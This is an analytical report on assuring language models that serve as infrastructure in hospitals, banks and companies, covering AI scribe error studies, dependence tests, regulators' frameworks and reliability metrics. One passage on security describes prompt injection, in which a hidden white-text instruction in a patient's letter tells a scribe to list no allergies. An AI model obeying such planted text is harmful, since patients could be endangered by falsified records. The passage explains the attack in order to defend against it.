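# Safety and reliability assurance of language models used as infrastructure in healthcare, finance and enterprise software

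## What a deployed language model consists of and what assurance means

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces text, code or instructions to other software. Hospitals use LLMs to draft notes that doctors sign. Banks use them to summarise documents and answer customers' questions, and companies use them to write code and run business software. Few of these organisations build their own model. Most rent access to one from a supplier such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, often through a software vendor whose product uses the model.

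Assurance is confidence that a system meets stated requirements, justified by evidence that others can examine. Engineers have long sought it for aircraft and medical devices, and banks have sought it for the models that price their loans. It is harder to get for LLMs, partly because the same request can produce different answers and partly because several companies control different parts of the system that a doctor or bank clerk uses.

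### How an LLM produces text

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it converts the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has the score *z*, its probability of coming next is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where *T*, the temperature, is a setting that the supplier or the developer chooses. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The loop continues until the draw produces a token that marks the end of the answer.

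Suppose that after the words "The patient is allergic to", the model gives "penicillin" a probability of 0.90 and "aspirin" 0.06 at a temperature of 1. About six requests in a hundred will continue with "aspirin", and the model will generate the rest of the text based on that word. Halving the temperature squares the ratio of the two probabilities, from 15:1 to 225:1, so "aspirin" appears in fewer than one request in 200. No step in generation checks whether the patient has the allergy. Including a transcript in the model's input makes the right word much more probable, but the model still generates true and false sentences in the same way.

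This random draw is the usual reason ChatGPT answers the same question differently on different occasions, according to a passage by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab reproduced in mbgsec's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). Answers often still vary when the temperature is set to zero, which makes the software always take the most probable token. Computers round numbers, so adding the same figures in a different order can change the last digit. If two tokens are almost equally probable, that small difference can change which one the software picks, and the answers diverge from there. Suppliers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of addition. Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines' finding that the main cause of the variation is changing server load, which alters the batch size.

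*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), from Morph, a vendor of code-editing software, reports that 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs. Using calculations that do not depend on batch size made all the runs match, with an overhead of about 34%. This repeatability helps an investigator reproduce an incident, but it does not make the answers correct, since a model can produce the same wrong answer every time. It also applies only to identical inputs, and no two consultations are identical.

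### The parts around the model

The deployed system consists of the model and its instructions, data sources, tools, filters, interface and human reviewers. An ambient scribe, a product that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note, has all of these parts. The table shows who usually controls what when a hospital buys a scribe from a software vendor that rents the model from another company.

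| Part | What it does in a scribe | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and its servers | Produces the draft note from the transcript | Model supplier |
| Instructions | Standing text in front of every transcript, such as the format of the note | Software vendor; the hospital may choose a template |
| Retrieved records | Add the patient's name, medicines and allergies to the model's input | Hospital holds the data; vendor determines what to fetch |
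| Tools | Let the system call other software, such as a drug database | Vendor builds the connection; hospital grants access |
| Filters | Block or flag unwanted inputs and outputs | Supplier and vendor, each with their own |
| Interface | Shows the draft for editing and signing | Vendor, and the maker of the hospital's record system |
| Reviewer | Corrects the draft and signs it | Hospital |

The division depends on the product. For a consumer chatbot, one company controls everything except what the user does. A bank that builds its own assistant on a supplier's API (an interface through which software sends requests directly to the model) writes the instructions, connects the tools and has to test both.

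Each part can fail while the others work. For example, a search tool can help only if the model calls it. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its models Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 triggered a web search 92% and 95% of the time, respectively, on more than 600 prompts about the US midterm elections. The models answered the remaining prompts without searching, so a better search engine would not have improved those answers.

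No single party sees the whole system. The hospital cannot inspect the model, and the model supplier does not know what the hospital's template leaves out. NHS England, which runs the health service in England, tells clinicians to check that their organisation has approved the AI scribe they want to use. This rightly makes approval a decision about the whole product, but the organisation then needs evidence about parts it does not control.

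### One clinical note, from conversation to record

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed public account of where AI scribes go wrong. The researchers put the same 142 consultations through three commercial products and compared the resulting 565 notes with the transcripts. The consultations included British ones between real clinicians and actors, American outpatient visits and scenarios that the researchers wrote. AI models proposed possible errors, and a panel of models from two developers then tried to refute each one. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes. That percentage depends heavily on the panel's instructions, and on a sample of the notes it ranged from 28% to 97% as the standard changed. The individual errors are better evidence than the rate, because physicians who checked small blind samples upheld 32 of 33 errors.

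The first component is the microphone, which captures only speech, so a rash that the doctor examines in silence is missing from the recording. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) makes a distinction that matters when tracing a gap in a note, which is that a fact may be absent because the model dropped it or because the recording never contained it. Bad audio can also lead to false content. In one chest-pain consultation in the census, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, and the draft listed a definite allergy to aspirin, a standard early treatment for a suspected heart attack.

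Speech recognition then turns the audio into a transcript and labels who spoke. The LLM works mainly from that transcript, so errors in it compound in the next step, as *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (2026) points out. The paper also cites work arguing that these errors most affect people with speech disorders or non-native accents. Drug names are an obvious source of error. In one consultation, Fox and colleagues found that Cetraben, a skin cream, had become cetirizine, an allergy tablet, in the note. That looks like a mishearing, but comparing finished notes with transcripts cannot prove which step caused the error.

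Many hospital products next add information from the patient's record. The three scribes in the census had no record to draw on and filled the gaps with invented details. One note called a patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy, where the name was inaudible. The share of notes with an error falls to 24.8% when invented identities and dates are excluded. A record would supply the name, but it can also introduce errors, because the medicines list may be out of date or the system may fetch the wrong patient's file. The census does not cover what a scribe does when the record and the conversation disagree.

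The LLM then drafts the note, and its errors read as competent medical prose. Two of the three products recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. An electrocardiogram that the patient still had to arrange was recorded as done in clinic that day. When a doctor proposed a thumb splint and immediately replaced it with a wrist brace, two products recorded the splint as applied. In another case, the doctor prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the draft gave half that dose.

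Some vendors run an automatic check on the draft before anyone reads it. A companion paper to the census, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), found that LLM checkers perform near chance at detecting what a note leaves out. It suggests this is because an omission leaves no text to examine. Clinicians who read the draft have a similar difficulty, since they must recall missing information from memory, whereas a false sentence is on the screen for them to delete.

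Once signed, the note enters the patient record, where a later doctor will assume that a colleague performed the invented examination. Another AI product may also retrieve the note as source material. If it repeats the false statement, anyone checking its output against the record would find the statement well supported.

### Safety, reliability, security, resilience and assurance

People use these words loosely and often as synonyms. They name different things, and a system can have one without another.

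Safety is the absence of unacceptable risk of harm. The invented aspirin allergy is a safety failure because it could lead a doctor to withhold a treatment. A misspelled street name in the same note is also an error, but it is hardly a safety failure unless the hospital mails test results to that address.

Reliability is the probability that a system does what is required, under stated conditions, over a stated number of uses. An AI scribe that drafts a correct and complete note in 98 of 100 routine consultations in English has a reliability of about 98% per note for such consultations, with an uncertainty that depends on the number of notes tested. The figure does not apply to psychiatric interviews or visits with an interpreter.

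A product can be reliable but unsafe if its requirements are poor. Fox and colleagues recorded 53 findings, all from one product, in which the note omitted the working diagnosis the doctor had stated. They attributed this to the product's note format. If the vendor specified a format with no place for a diagnosis, the product reliably meets its specification, but a later doctor sees a treatment plan without the reason for it. Conversely, a scribe that stops with an error message whenever the sound is poor is unreliable but fairly safe, provided the doctor notices and writes the note by hand.

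Security is protection against people who try to make the system misbehave, steal its data or shut it down. For example, a patient might upload a letter containing a hidden instruction to list no allergies, written in white text on a white background. If the model wrongly treats that text as an instruction to follow, the attack, known as prompt injection, succeeds. Testing the system on a thousand ordinary letters would not reveal this weakness, so a high reliability figure is not evidence that the system is secure against someone who can choose its input.

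Resilience is the ability to keep an essential service going, and to recover, when a component fails. If the model supplier's servers go down, a clinic whose staff still write notes themselves runs late, but one that has arranged its appointments around the scribe may have to send patients home, however good the scribe's drafts are.

Unlike the other four, assurance concerns what people have grounds to believe. Two hospitals run the same scribe with the same settings. One has checked several hundred drafts from its own clinics and kept the results where an outsider can examine them. The other has only the vendor's brochure. Their patients may be equally safe, but only the first hospital has assurance. It might present its evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting.

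### Why a test of the model is not a test of the product

A dispute over chatbots and elections shows that test results can depend heavily on how the tester reaches a model. In October 2026 the consulting firm Dewey Square Group put voting questions to seven chatbots on behalf of the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reported the findings for the US public broadcaster NPR. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of answers on voting logistics were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Error rates depended more on the chatbot than on the question: Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot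 one in four and OpenAI's ChatGPT one in ten.

Anthropic replied that the testers had done part of their work through the developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The testers said they had compared Claude's answers through that interface with its answers on the web and found them similar.

Both statements can be true. If error rates were similar on the two routes, the website's safeguards made little difference on these questions, and the one-in-three figure is a fair estimate of the error rate voters encountered. But the comparison was internal, and two routes with "comparable" error rates can still fail on different questions. A tester could settle the matter by putting the same questions through both routes on the same day, recording the model version and settings, and comparing the answers pair by pair.

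The date matters because the products changed during the month of the test, so the same model could have given a wrong answer early in October and a right one at the end. The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026) reported on October 15 that Claude would draw on the database of Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles official voting information. Two days later, EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) reported that answers about polling places were still expected later in the month. On October 20, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced that ChatGPT was connected to the same database.

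NPR also ran its own test, asking five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first, but four listed candidates after two or three prompts, some of which said the user was in a hurry. A test with one question per chatbot would have recorded five refusals. Anthropic said it had since changed the default instructions for Claude on its website to improve such answers. A company that uses Claude through the developer interface writes its own instructions, so its product may not get that improvement.

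The developer interface is still worth testing, even though it is a doubtful stand-in for the consumer website. The organisers of an earlier election test, described in the Las Vegas Sun in 2024, used developer interfaces and acknowledged that these do not always give the same answers as the public chatbots, but added that other AI services rely on them. A hospital's scribe or a bank's assistant is usually one of those services. Testing the consumer website or the bare model would then be a mistake, because the hospital's staff will use neither.

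The scribe census has the same problem. One of its three products had an error in 21.3% of notes, against 40.4% and 42.3% for the other two. But that product received written transcripts through an API, while the others had to work from replayed audio. Fox and colleagues decline to rank the products, partly for this reason. The lowest error rate might mislead a buyer, because that product did not have to transcribe any audio.

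A trial in the hospital's own clinics, with its microphones, records and doctors, tests all the parts together. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* covers integration and piloting for organisations that adopt a scribe. The result still applies only to the configuration in the trial. The researchers got no version number from any of the three products in the census, so they could link their findings to a date but not to a version. A hospital in that position would struggle to tell whether the scribe it now runs is the same version it piloted.

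## When a language model becomes infrastructure

A hospital can easily stop using an AI scribe at the end of a pilot, because its doctors were writing their own notes a month earlier and its appointments are still long enough for them to do so. Three years later, stopping may be harder even if the scribe makes no more errors than before. The hospital may have shortened appointments, laid off its medical typists and hired junior doctors who have never written the notes for a full clinic.

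An organisation uses a language model as infrastructure when one of its essential processes depends on the model. Dependence here is a matter of time. Let *D* be the longest interruption the process can bear before serious harm follows. Let *R* be the time the organisation would need to run the process adequately by other means, whether with its own staff or with another product. The process depends on the model if

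$$R > D$$

A hospital depends on the system that drafts its discharge letters if it must send them within a day but would need a week to find enough people to write them. A payroll office whose staff could do its system's work by hand in two days, with a week to spare, does not depend on that system.

### Five tests

| Test | Question | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | How many outputs does the organisation use, and what share of the process do they cover? | Usage logs |
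| Essential process | What harm follows if the process stops, and how soon? | Interviews with the people who run it; past outages |
| Manual fallback | Could today's staff do today's volume of work without the model? | A day with the model switched off |
| Substitution | How long would it take to connect and test another product? | A trial migration |
| Authority to act | Can an output take effect before a person approves it? | The system's list of permissions |

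The essential-process test gives *D*. The fallback and substitution tests each give a time, and *R* is the shorter of the two. High volume creates dependence indirectly by making the fallback harder to sustain. Five clerks can cover for a system that writes 50 letters a day, but not for one that writes 5,000. The system's authority to act determines how much damage a wrong output does before anyone can stop it.

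### Wide use, high risk and critical infrastructure

If all 10,000 employees of a company use a drafting assistant for e-mail, the assistant passes the volume test but fails the others, because without it people would just write more slowly. The result is different for a complaints department that has a legal deadline for answering and has halved its staff because the assistant drafts the replies. The assistant is infrastructure for that department and a convenience for the rest of the company, so an organisation has to apply the tests to each process separately.

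High-risk use, where a wrong output can do serious harm, differs from infrastructural use, where a missing output can do so. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, addresses the danger of wrong outputs in a framework for its examiners. It suggests classifying systems by the consequences of failure, the degree of human oversight and how much agency the bank has given them, rather than by technical sophistication (OCC, 2026). A simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting.

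Suppose that a bank has an agent that releases large payments when the normal system is down, which happens four times a year. Although the agent is rarely used, its full authority over these payments makes the use plainly high-risk. Whether it is also infrastructure depends on the fallback. If two officers with the right credentials can release the payments before the day's cut-off, the bank can do without the agent. If those officers have left and nobody has replaced them, the agent is infrastructure, even at four uses a year. Rare use also makes the situation harder to assess, because nobody notices on an ordinary day that the fallback is missing, and ten years of faultless service would amount to only 40 uses.

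Some dependence develops without any decision by the organisation. *Workplace Policy Awareness, Training, and Supervisory Support*, a study of nurses, notes that individual clinicians can freely use general-purpose chatbots, unlike the clinical systems that hospitals select and manage. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a survey in which many physicians said they now use AI to review medical literature and make clinical decisions. One doctor who loses access to a chatbot can switch to another or use a textbook. But a hospital that applies the tests only to products it has bought will miss this use.

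"Critical infrastructure" is a legal and policy label. In the United States, according to the technology nonprofit OpenMined, it covers systems, networks and assets whose loss would significantly affect national security, economic stability, public health or safety. Healthcare and financial services are among the sectors that carry the label. A chatbot that tells hospital visitors where to park is used in such a sector but is not infrastructure under the five tests, while a law firm, which belongs to no such sector, may be unable to meet a court deadline without its model.

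The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the US government to designate the AI sector, from model developers to data centres, as critical infrastructure. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) gives the group's main reasons, which are that many public and private services already rely on the sector and that one attack could spread through several industries. Designation would make federal resources available to protect suppliers, but each hospital would still have to find out whether its clinics can run without its AI scribe.

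### Hospitals, banks and companies in 2026

US hospitals adopted generative AI, which includes LLMs, within a few years. In 2024, 31.5% of 2,174 hospitals had it in their electronic record systems and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*. Predictive AI, which calculates risks such as sepsis from patient data, was more common at the time, at 71% of hospitals, according to the US government's health-technology office, ASTP (2025). That order has since reversed, according to the title of a more recent study, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*.

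The 2026 figures look contradictory until one asks what each survey counted:

- Of 120 US health systems that a market research firm polled, 75% used at least one AI application, up from 59% in 2025, as Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026) reported.
- More than 80% of respondents used AI at work in the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which questioned 1,692 physicians. Most of that use was for documentation and summaries.
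- Only 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI in early autumn, according to Census Bureau data charted in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. A small therapy practice is a business in that count just as a hospital group is.

These measures of wide use do not show whether a hospital could cope without the systems, and the best available evidence on that is indirect. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*, a review of research, cites a multisite study in which ambient scribes saved 13.4 minutes of work in the record system per eight hours of scheduled appointments. Clinicians saw about half an extra patient a week. On those averages, a clinic that lost its scribe would finish about a quarter of an hour late, so the typical clinic in that study had not come to depend on it. Some clinics may depend on it more because they have cut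 support staff or filled the time saved with appointments. The estimate also assumes that doctors can still write notes as fast as they used to, and 88% of the physicians in the American Medical Association's survey were at least mildly concerned about loss of skills. The survey did not measure whether skills had declined, but a hospital could test this by switching the scribe off for a day.

Language models used for billing are further from being infrastructure, even where their use is growing. About 37% of US health systems, and 48% of large ones, use generative AI for billing and payment, according to figures in HIT Consultant. If the model fails, a hospital can usually wait some days for the money, which gives staff time to find another way to bill.

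Evidence on how much authority AI systems have to act is better for banks. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority, drew responses from 196 firms, of which 105 answered the detailed questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reported that 80% of those 105 had deployed agents, but the survey's definition of agents includes systems that only support a person's decision. About 46% of firms had systems that carry out actions within predefined rules, and 22% had systems that need human approval for certain actions. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents that initiate and execute actions with little human involvement.

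Including plans for the coming year, no more than 9% of the firms expected to use agents to make trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, so few UK firms resemble the bank with the payment agent. Given the OCC's point about simple agents, the 46% deserve more attention than the 2%, because a predefined rule can still permit a harmful action. The regulators said the results describe the firms that took part, and cautioned against direct comparison with earlier years.

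Elsewhere in finance, firms use AI mostly for internal work. The Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 79% of firms were at least piloting process automation, and that four of the five most common uses of AI were in the back office. Some back-office work is essential. A bank that cannot settle trades and reconcile accounts for two days is in serious trouble.

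There is less evidence about companies in general. In Census Bureau data, 24.6% of US businesses used AI in the two weeks to October 4, 2026, up from 17.3% in November 2025. Businesses that use AI to write advertisements are counted the same way as those that use it to run their order systems. In the UK financial survey, the most widely deployed agents were for office productivity and coding. A company can go back to writing code by hand if its programmers review every change the agents make. It loses that fallback, even if it still employs programmers, when agents have written large parts of its software that no employee understands.

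### Why dependence changes the safety requirements

The argument has four premises:

1. At high volume, rare errors occur in predictable numbers.
2. People check each output less thoroughly.
3. Switching the system off does harm.
4. One fault affects many users at once.

If they hold, the evidence and safeguards that were good enough for a pilot are no longer good enough.

The premise about rare errors is arithmetic. Suppose that a scribe makes one serious error per 10,000 notes and that a hospital pilots it on 2,000 notes. If errors strike independently, the chance of seeing at least one is

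$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{2000} \approx 1-e^{-0.2} \approx 0.18$$

The pilot therefore has an 82% chance of producing no serious errors. Even a scribe with ten times the error rate would produce none about 14% of the time. If a hospital group then uses the product for 5 million notes a year, it should expect about 500 serious errors annually, with the number falling between roughly 455 and 545 in 19 years out of 20. That volume is plausible, since the review of emergency-department research mentions one rollout with more than 2.5 million uses.

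Real errors are not independent. A scribe may get the same drug name wrong every time a particular doctor says it, or fail mainly in visits with an interpreter. For a given average error rate, this clustering makes a pilot even less likely to include an error. The expected number of errors is still 500 a year, though they may arrive in batches.

Each patient's risk is still one in 10,000, and a large hospital group also makes more human errors than a small one, so 500 errors a year are not by themselves a reason to reject the scribe. But they do change what the hospital can reasonably plan for. A serious error was only a possibility during the pilot, whereas at 5 million notes a year the hospital can expect more than one a day on average. If it has no way to find and correct these errors, it has in effect decided to leave them in the records.

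Checking becomes less thorough partly because thorough checking would take up the time saved. If a clinician sees 16 patients in eight scheduled hours, the 13.4 minutes saved come to about 50 seconds per note, so one more minute spent checking each note would more than cancel the saving. Reviewers' vigilance also tends to decline when a system is usually right. The premise that checking declines is weaker than the arithmetic about rare errors, because an organisation can pay for more checking or concentrate it on doses and allergies.

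In a pilot, organisations normally stop a system they doubt. Stopping causes little disruption, so suspicion is reason enough. Once *R* exceeds *D*, the organisation has to compare the harm of stopping with the harm of continuing. Suppose an update raises the scribe's serious error rate tenfold, to one in 1,000. A group that produces 5 million notes a year produces almost 14,000 a day, so each further day of use adds about 14 serious errors. If the group stops using the scribe, doctors must write those 14,000 notes themselves or cancel appointments. Stopping is clearly right if they can write the notes. Otherwise, managers may keep running a system they know is faulty, which would be a reasonable decision, although better preparation could have avoided the situation.

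Copies of the same language model tend to make the same mistakes, whereas different doctors make different ones. A faulty update also reaches every copy at the same time. When hospitals share a failure in this way, one cannot count on a neighbouring hospital to take its patients. Many organisations also rent from the same few suppliers, so the problem extends beyond a single product. Some errors remain local, such as those caused by a bad microphone in one room.

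### The requirements that follow

Continuity requires the essential process to keep running at a stated minimum level without the model. For a hospital clinic, this might mean seeing at least 80% of booked patients on a day when the AI scribe is down. The hospital has to test this by switching the scribe off, because a written plan cannot show whether staff still have the skill and time to work without it.

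Change control means that no new model version, instruction or tool enters live use until it has passed the tests the old configuration passed, and that the organisation can restore the old configuration if the new one fails. A buyer cannot do this alone, since none of the three scribes in the census by Fox and colleagues came with a version number. The contract therefore has to require the vendor to announce changes and keep the previous version available for a time. If the vendor refuses, the buyer can at least run a fixed set of recorded consultations through the product every day and check whether the output changes.

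Monitoring is meant to find errors too rare to appear in the pilot's 2,000 notes. It needs samples of live output, reports from staff and someone with the authority to act on them. In the Bank of England survey, 94% of the financial firms that answered in full had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and about the same share reported periodic reviews.

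Recovery includes repairing the damage as well as restarting the service. If a hospital discovers in June that the scribe has been halving paracetamol doses since March, it must find the affected notes, correct them and contact patients where necessary. It can do this only if it has recorded which version and which instructions produced each note, and it needs to know whose job this is. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists evidence collection and the division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users among the matters that still need work. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI.

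### The Carnegie paper and NIST's concept note

In *Load-Bearing* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, December 3, 2026), Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky argue that operators of US critical infrastructure, in the legal sense of the term, are adopting AI faster than they can protect against its risks. They expect AI to gradually displace human labour, which would increase reliance on it and leave people fewer opportunities to intervene or reverse course. AI also depends on infrastructure for power, water and telecommunications, so a failure in the electricity grid could disable an AI system that helps to manage the grid.

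Their most useful claim is that resilience measures are needed now, before changing course becomes prohibitively expensive. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and acquired security problems that they still struggle with. The comparison supports the view that adding protection later is expensive, but it is weaker evidence about how soon it will become prohibitively so, which surely differs between a power station and a clinic. In *From Code to Concrete*, Kolasky proposes stress-testing the infrastructure behind AI so that a failure in one component does not become a system-wide outage.

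The Carnegie paper somewhat understates how serious an AI failure at a bank could be. It contrasts a failure at a bank, which might cause an unneeded fraud alert, with one at a utility, which might cut off power or water. This compares a single wrong output with the loss of a whole service. A bank that could not process payments for two days would be a fairer comparison.

NIST's contribution is at an earlier stage. On April 7, 2026, *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced a "profile" that applies NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, its voluntary general guide to managing AI risks, to trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. The profile is meant to help operators choose risk management practices and state their requirements to developers and others in the supply chain. The note mentions rigorous testing, resistance to attack, visibility across the supply chain, deterministic behaviour,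 explainability, graceful degradation and fail-safe operation.

Some of these carry over to language models better than others. Deterministic behaviour would make a model's answers repeatable, though not necessarily correct. Graceful degradation means losing function in visible steps. A scribe would degrade gracefully if it marked an inaudible answer about allergies as inaudible, instead of guessing, and left the rest of the note intact. Fail-safe operation usually means that a system enters a harmless state when something goes wrong, which for most software means stopping with an error message. Dependence makes stopping harmful when *R* exceeds *D*, so a fail-safe design must then include a fallback that takes over the work.

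Most of the note's examples concern machinery, such as plant monitoring, robots and data centre management. ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) lists energy, water and transportation among the sectors the profile will address. According to the note, the profile is meant to serve all critical infrastructure sectors, so it should eventually include something for hospitals and banks. On its *Concept Note* page, NIST invites them to join a community of interest and comment. NIST does not appear to have published a draft of the profile by early December 2026, so for now a hospital cannot ask a vendor to comply with it.

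### Existing rules and the cost of refusing

One objection is that none of this needs new rules. Hospitals have long had procedures for when the electronic record is down, and banks have rules for outsourcing and software changes. The OCC largely takes this view. It tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and it doesn't require banks to define a separate risk appetite for it. Its framework already has a pillar on resilience, which covers a bank's ability to detect, contain and recover from failures while critical processes continue. This pillar is close to the requirements for continuity, monitoring and recovery.

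The objection holds for the categories but is less convincing about the tests within them. Outage procedures begin when someone notices that the system is down, but an AI scribe that has started to leave out diagnoses still produces fluent notes on time. Software change control depends on the buyer knowing when a change has happened. The OCC's framework also implies that familiar controls need reworking. According to a footnote, the principles in the agency's 2026 bulletin on model risk management apply to models that are neither generative nor agentic, and the framework then describes sixteen components for examiners to consider. These components are illustrative, not binding, so a bank could fully comply with existing rules and still have no tested way to work without its model.

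The other objection is that caution also harms people. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026) calls for moving beyond isolated pilots to rapid use across the whole sector, and cites better fraud detection among the benefits. A bank that delays such a system for a year lets through fraud that it could have stopped. The review of emergency-department research reports that clinicians who use scribes spend less time on documentation and are less exhausted, and in a randomised trial two scribe products improved clinicians' well-being. According to the same review, researchers still need to evaluate patient outcomes and the quality of the notes.

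The harm from this delay depends on how often doctors' own notes contain serious errors, which pilots often neglect to measure. A hospital can measure that rate only while its doctors still write their own notes. Suppose the rate is one in 5,000. Across 5 million notes a year, doctors would make 1,000 serious errors, and a scribe with a rate of one in 10,000 would make 500. Each month of further testing would then allow about 42 serious errors that the scribe would have prevented, and rejecting the scribe would allow 500 a year. If the doctors' rate were instead one in 20,000, the scribe would double the number of serious errors, and the delay would protect patients.

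## How reliability is defined and measured

To find out whether its AI scribe makes fewer serious errors than its doctors, a hospital has to measure both error rates. Rates near one in 10,000 are hard to measure because so few errors turn up in any affordable test. A single rate also leaves out much of what the hospital needs to know, such as how dangerous the errors are and whether anything warns the doctor about them.

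### Reliability for a stated use

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, adapt the standard engineering definition of software reliability to LLMs. They describe the conditions of use with an operational profile, which lists the kinds of task that users bring and how often each occurs. If *p* is the chance of success on a task drawn at random from the profile, and the tasks are independent, the probability of completing the next *n* tasks without a failure is

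$$R(n) = p^n$$

The profile can matter as much as the choice of model. In their tests, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, correctly answered 90.9% of yes/no questions about short passages but solved only 42.0% of data-science programming problems. *p* would be about 0.81 for a company whose staff bring 80% reading questions and 20% programming problems, and 0.52 if the shares were reversed. A benchmark score is an average over the benchmark's mix of tasks, which is unlikely to match any particular company's work.

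Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, doubt that this definition can yet be applied to agents, which are LLM systems that act through other software. An agent can reach the right result by breaking a rule, so it is unclear what counts as a failure. Nor can anyone list in advance every web page or request an agent will meet. The researchers therefore measure several properties separately. Their objection is strong for a general assistant that browses the web but weaker for a hospital scribe, because the hospital can count its consultations by type and write down which errors it considers serious.

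### Accuracy, consistency, robustness, calibration and severity

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used 26 of its airline tasks. They ran every task five times, with the temperature set to zero where the supplier allowed it.

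**Average accuracy** is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent with 60% accuracy might always succeed on the same 60% of tasks, or it might have a 60% chance on every task. A company can avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but it can't do this with the second, which could fail on any task.

**Consistency** separates the two agents. If a share *p̂* of the runs of task *t* succeed, and there are *T* tasks, the score is

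$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(2\hat p_t-1\right)^2$$

The first agent scores 1. The second would score 0.04 over very many runs, but with only five runs per task it would average about 0.23, because small samples make an agent look more consistent than it is. An agent that fails every task every time also scores 1, so the score means little without the agent's accuracy.

Published results often combine repeated attempts in one of two ways. If *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, known as pass@k, is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that all of them succeed is *p*^*k*. For an agent with a 60% chance of success on every task, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 99%, and the chance that all five succeed is 8%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can run five versions of some code and keep the one that works.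 The second measure suits an agent that handles refund requests, because each customer gets one answer and customers with the same claim should get the same one.

**Robustness** is the ability to keep working when the wording or the surroundings change in ways that should not matter. For rewording, the measure is

$$R_{\text{prompt}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy on reworded tasks}}{\text{accuracy on original tasks}},\,1\right)$$

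The researchers reworded instructions as hurried users might type them, with typos and abbreviations. They also renamed data fields and made some calls to other software fail. Most models handled the renamed fields and failed calls well, but several lost noticeably more accuracy when the wording changed, especially on GAIA. The good scores on failed calls are weaker evidence than they look. The test introduced a fault in 20% of calls, but according to the paper's pseudocode, the test software then retried up to three times, so only about 2% of calls failed permanently. The ratio for rewording can also hide problems, since new wording that breaks ten tasks and fixes ten others scores a perfect 1. Comparing results task by task would reveal these changes.

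**Calibration** is the match between stated confidence and the actual hit rate. If a system says it is 90% sure of each of 100 answers, about 90 should be right. To measure the mismatch, a tester sorts *N* answers into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence *c̄* with its accuracy *ȳ*:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left|\bar y_b-\bar c_b\right|$$

Here *n_b* is the number of answers in bin *b*. A system that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence has no calibration error, but a reviewer cannot use its confidence to decide which answers to check. That requires discrimination, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong),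 depends on both calibration and discrimination.

Newer models in the Princeton study were better calibrated, but on GAIA their discrimination (how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones) had not noticeably improved, and in some models it had worsened. For most models on τ-bench, using confidence to set aside doubtful cases worked no better than setting cases aside at random. A bank whose staff check only low-confidence answers may therefore be checking the wrong ones.

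**Severity** measures how bad the failures are. Rabanser and colleagues give each rule violation a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 and calculate

$$\text{risk} = \Pr(\text{violation}) \times \text{average severity of violations}$$

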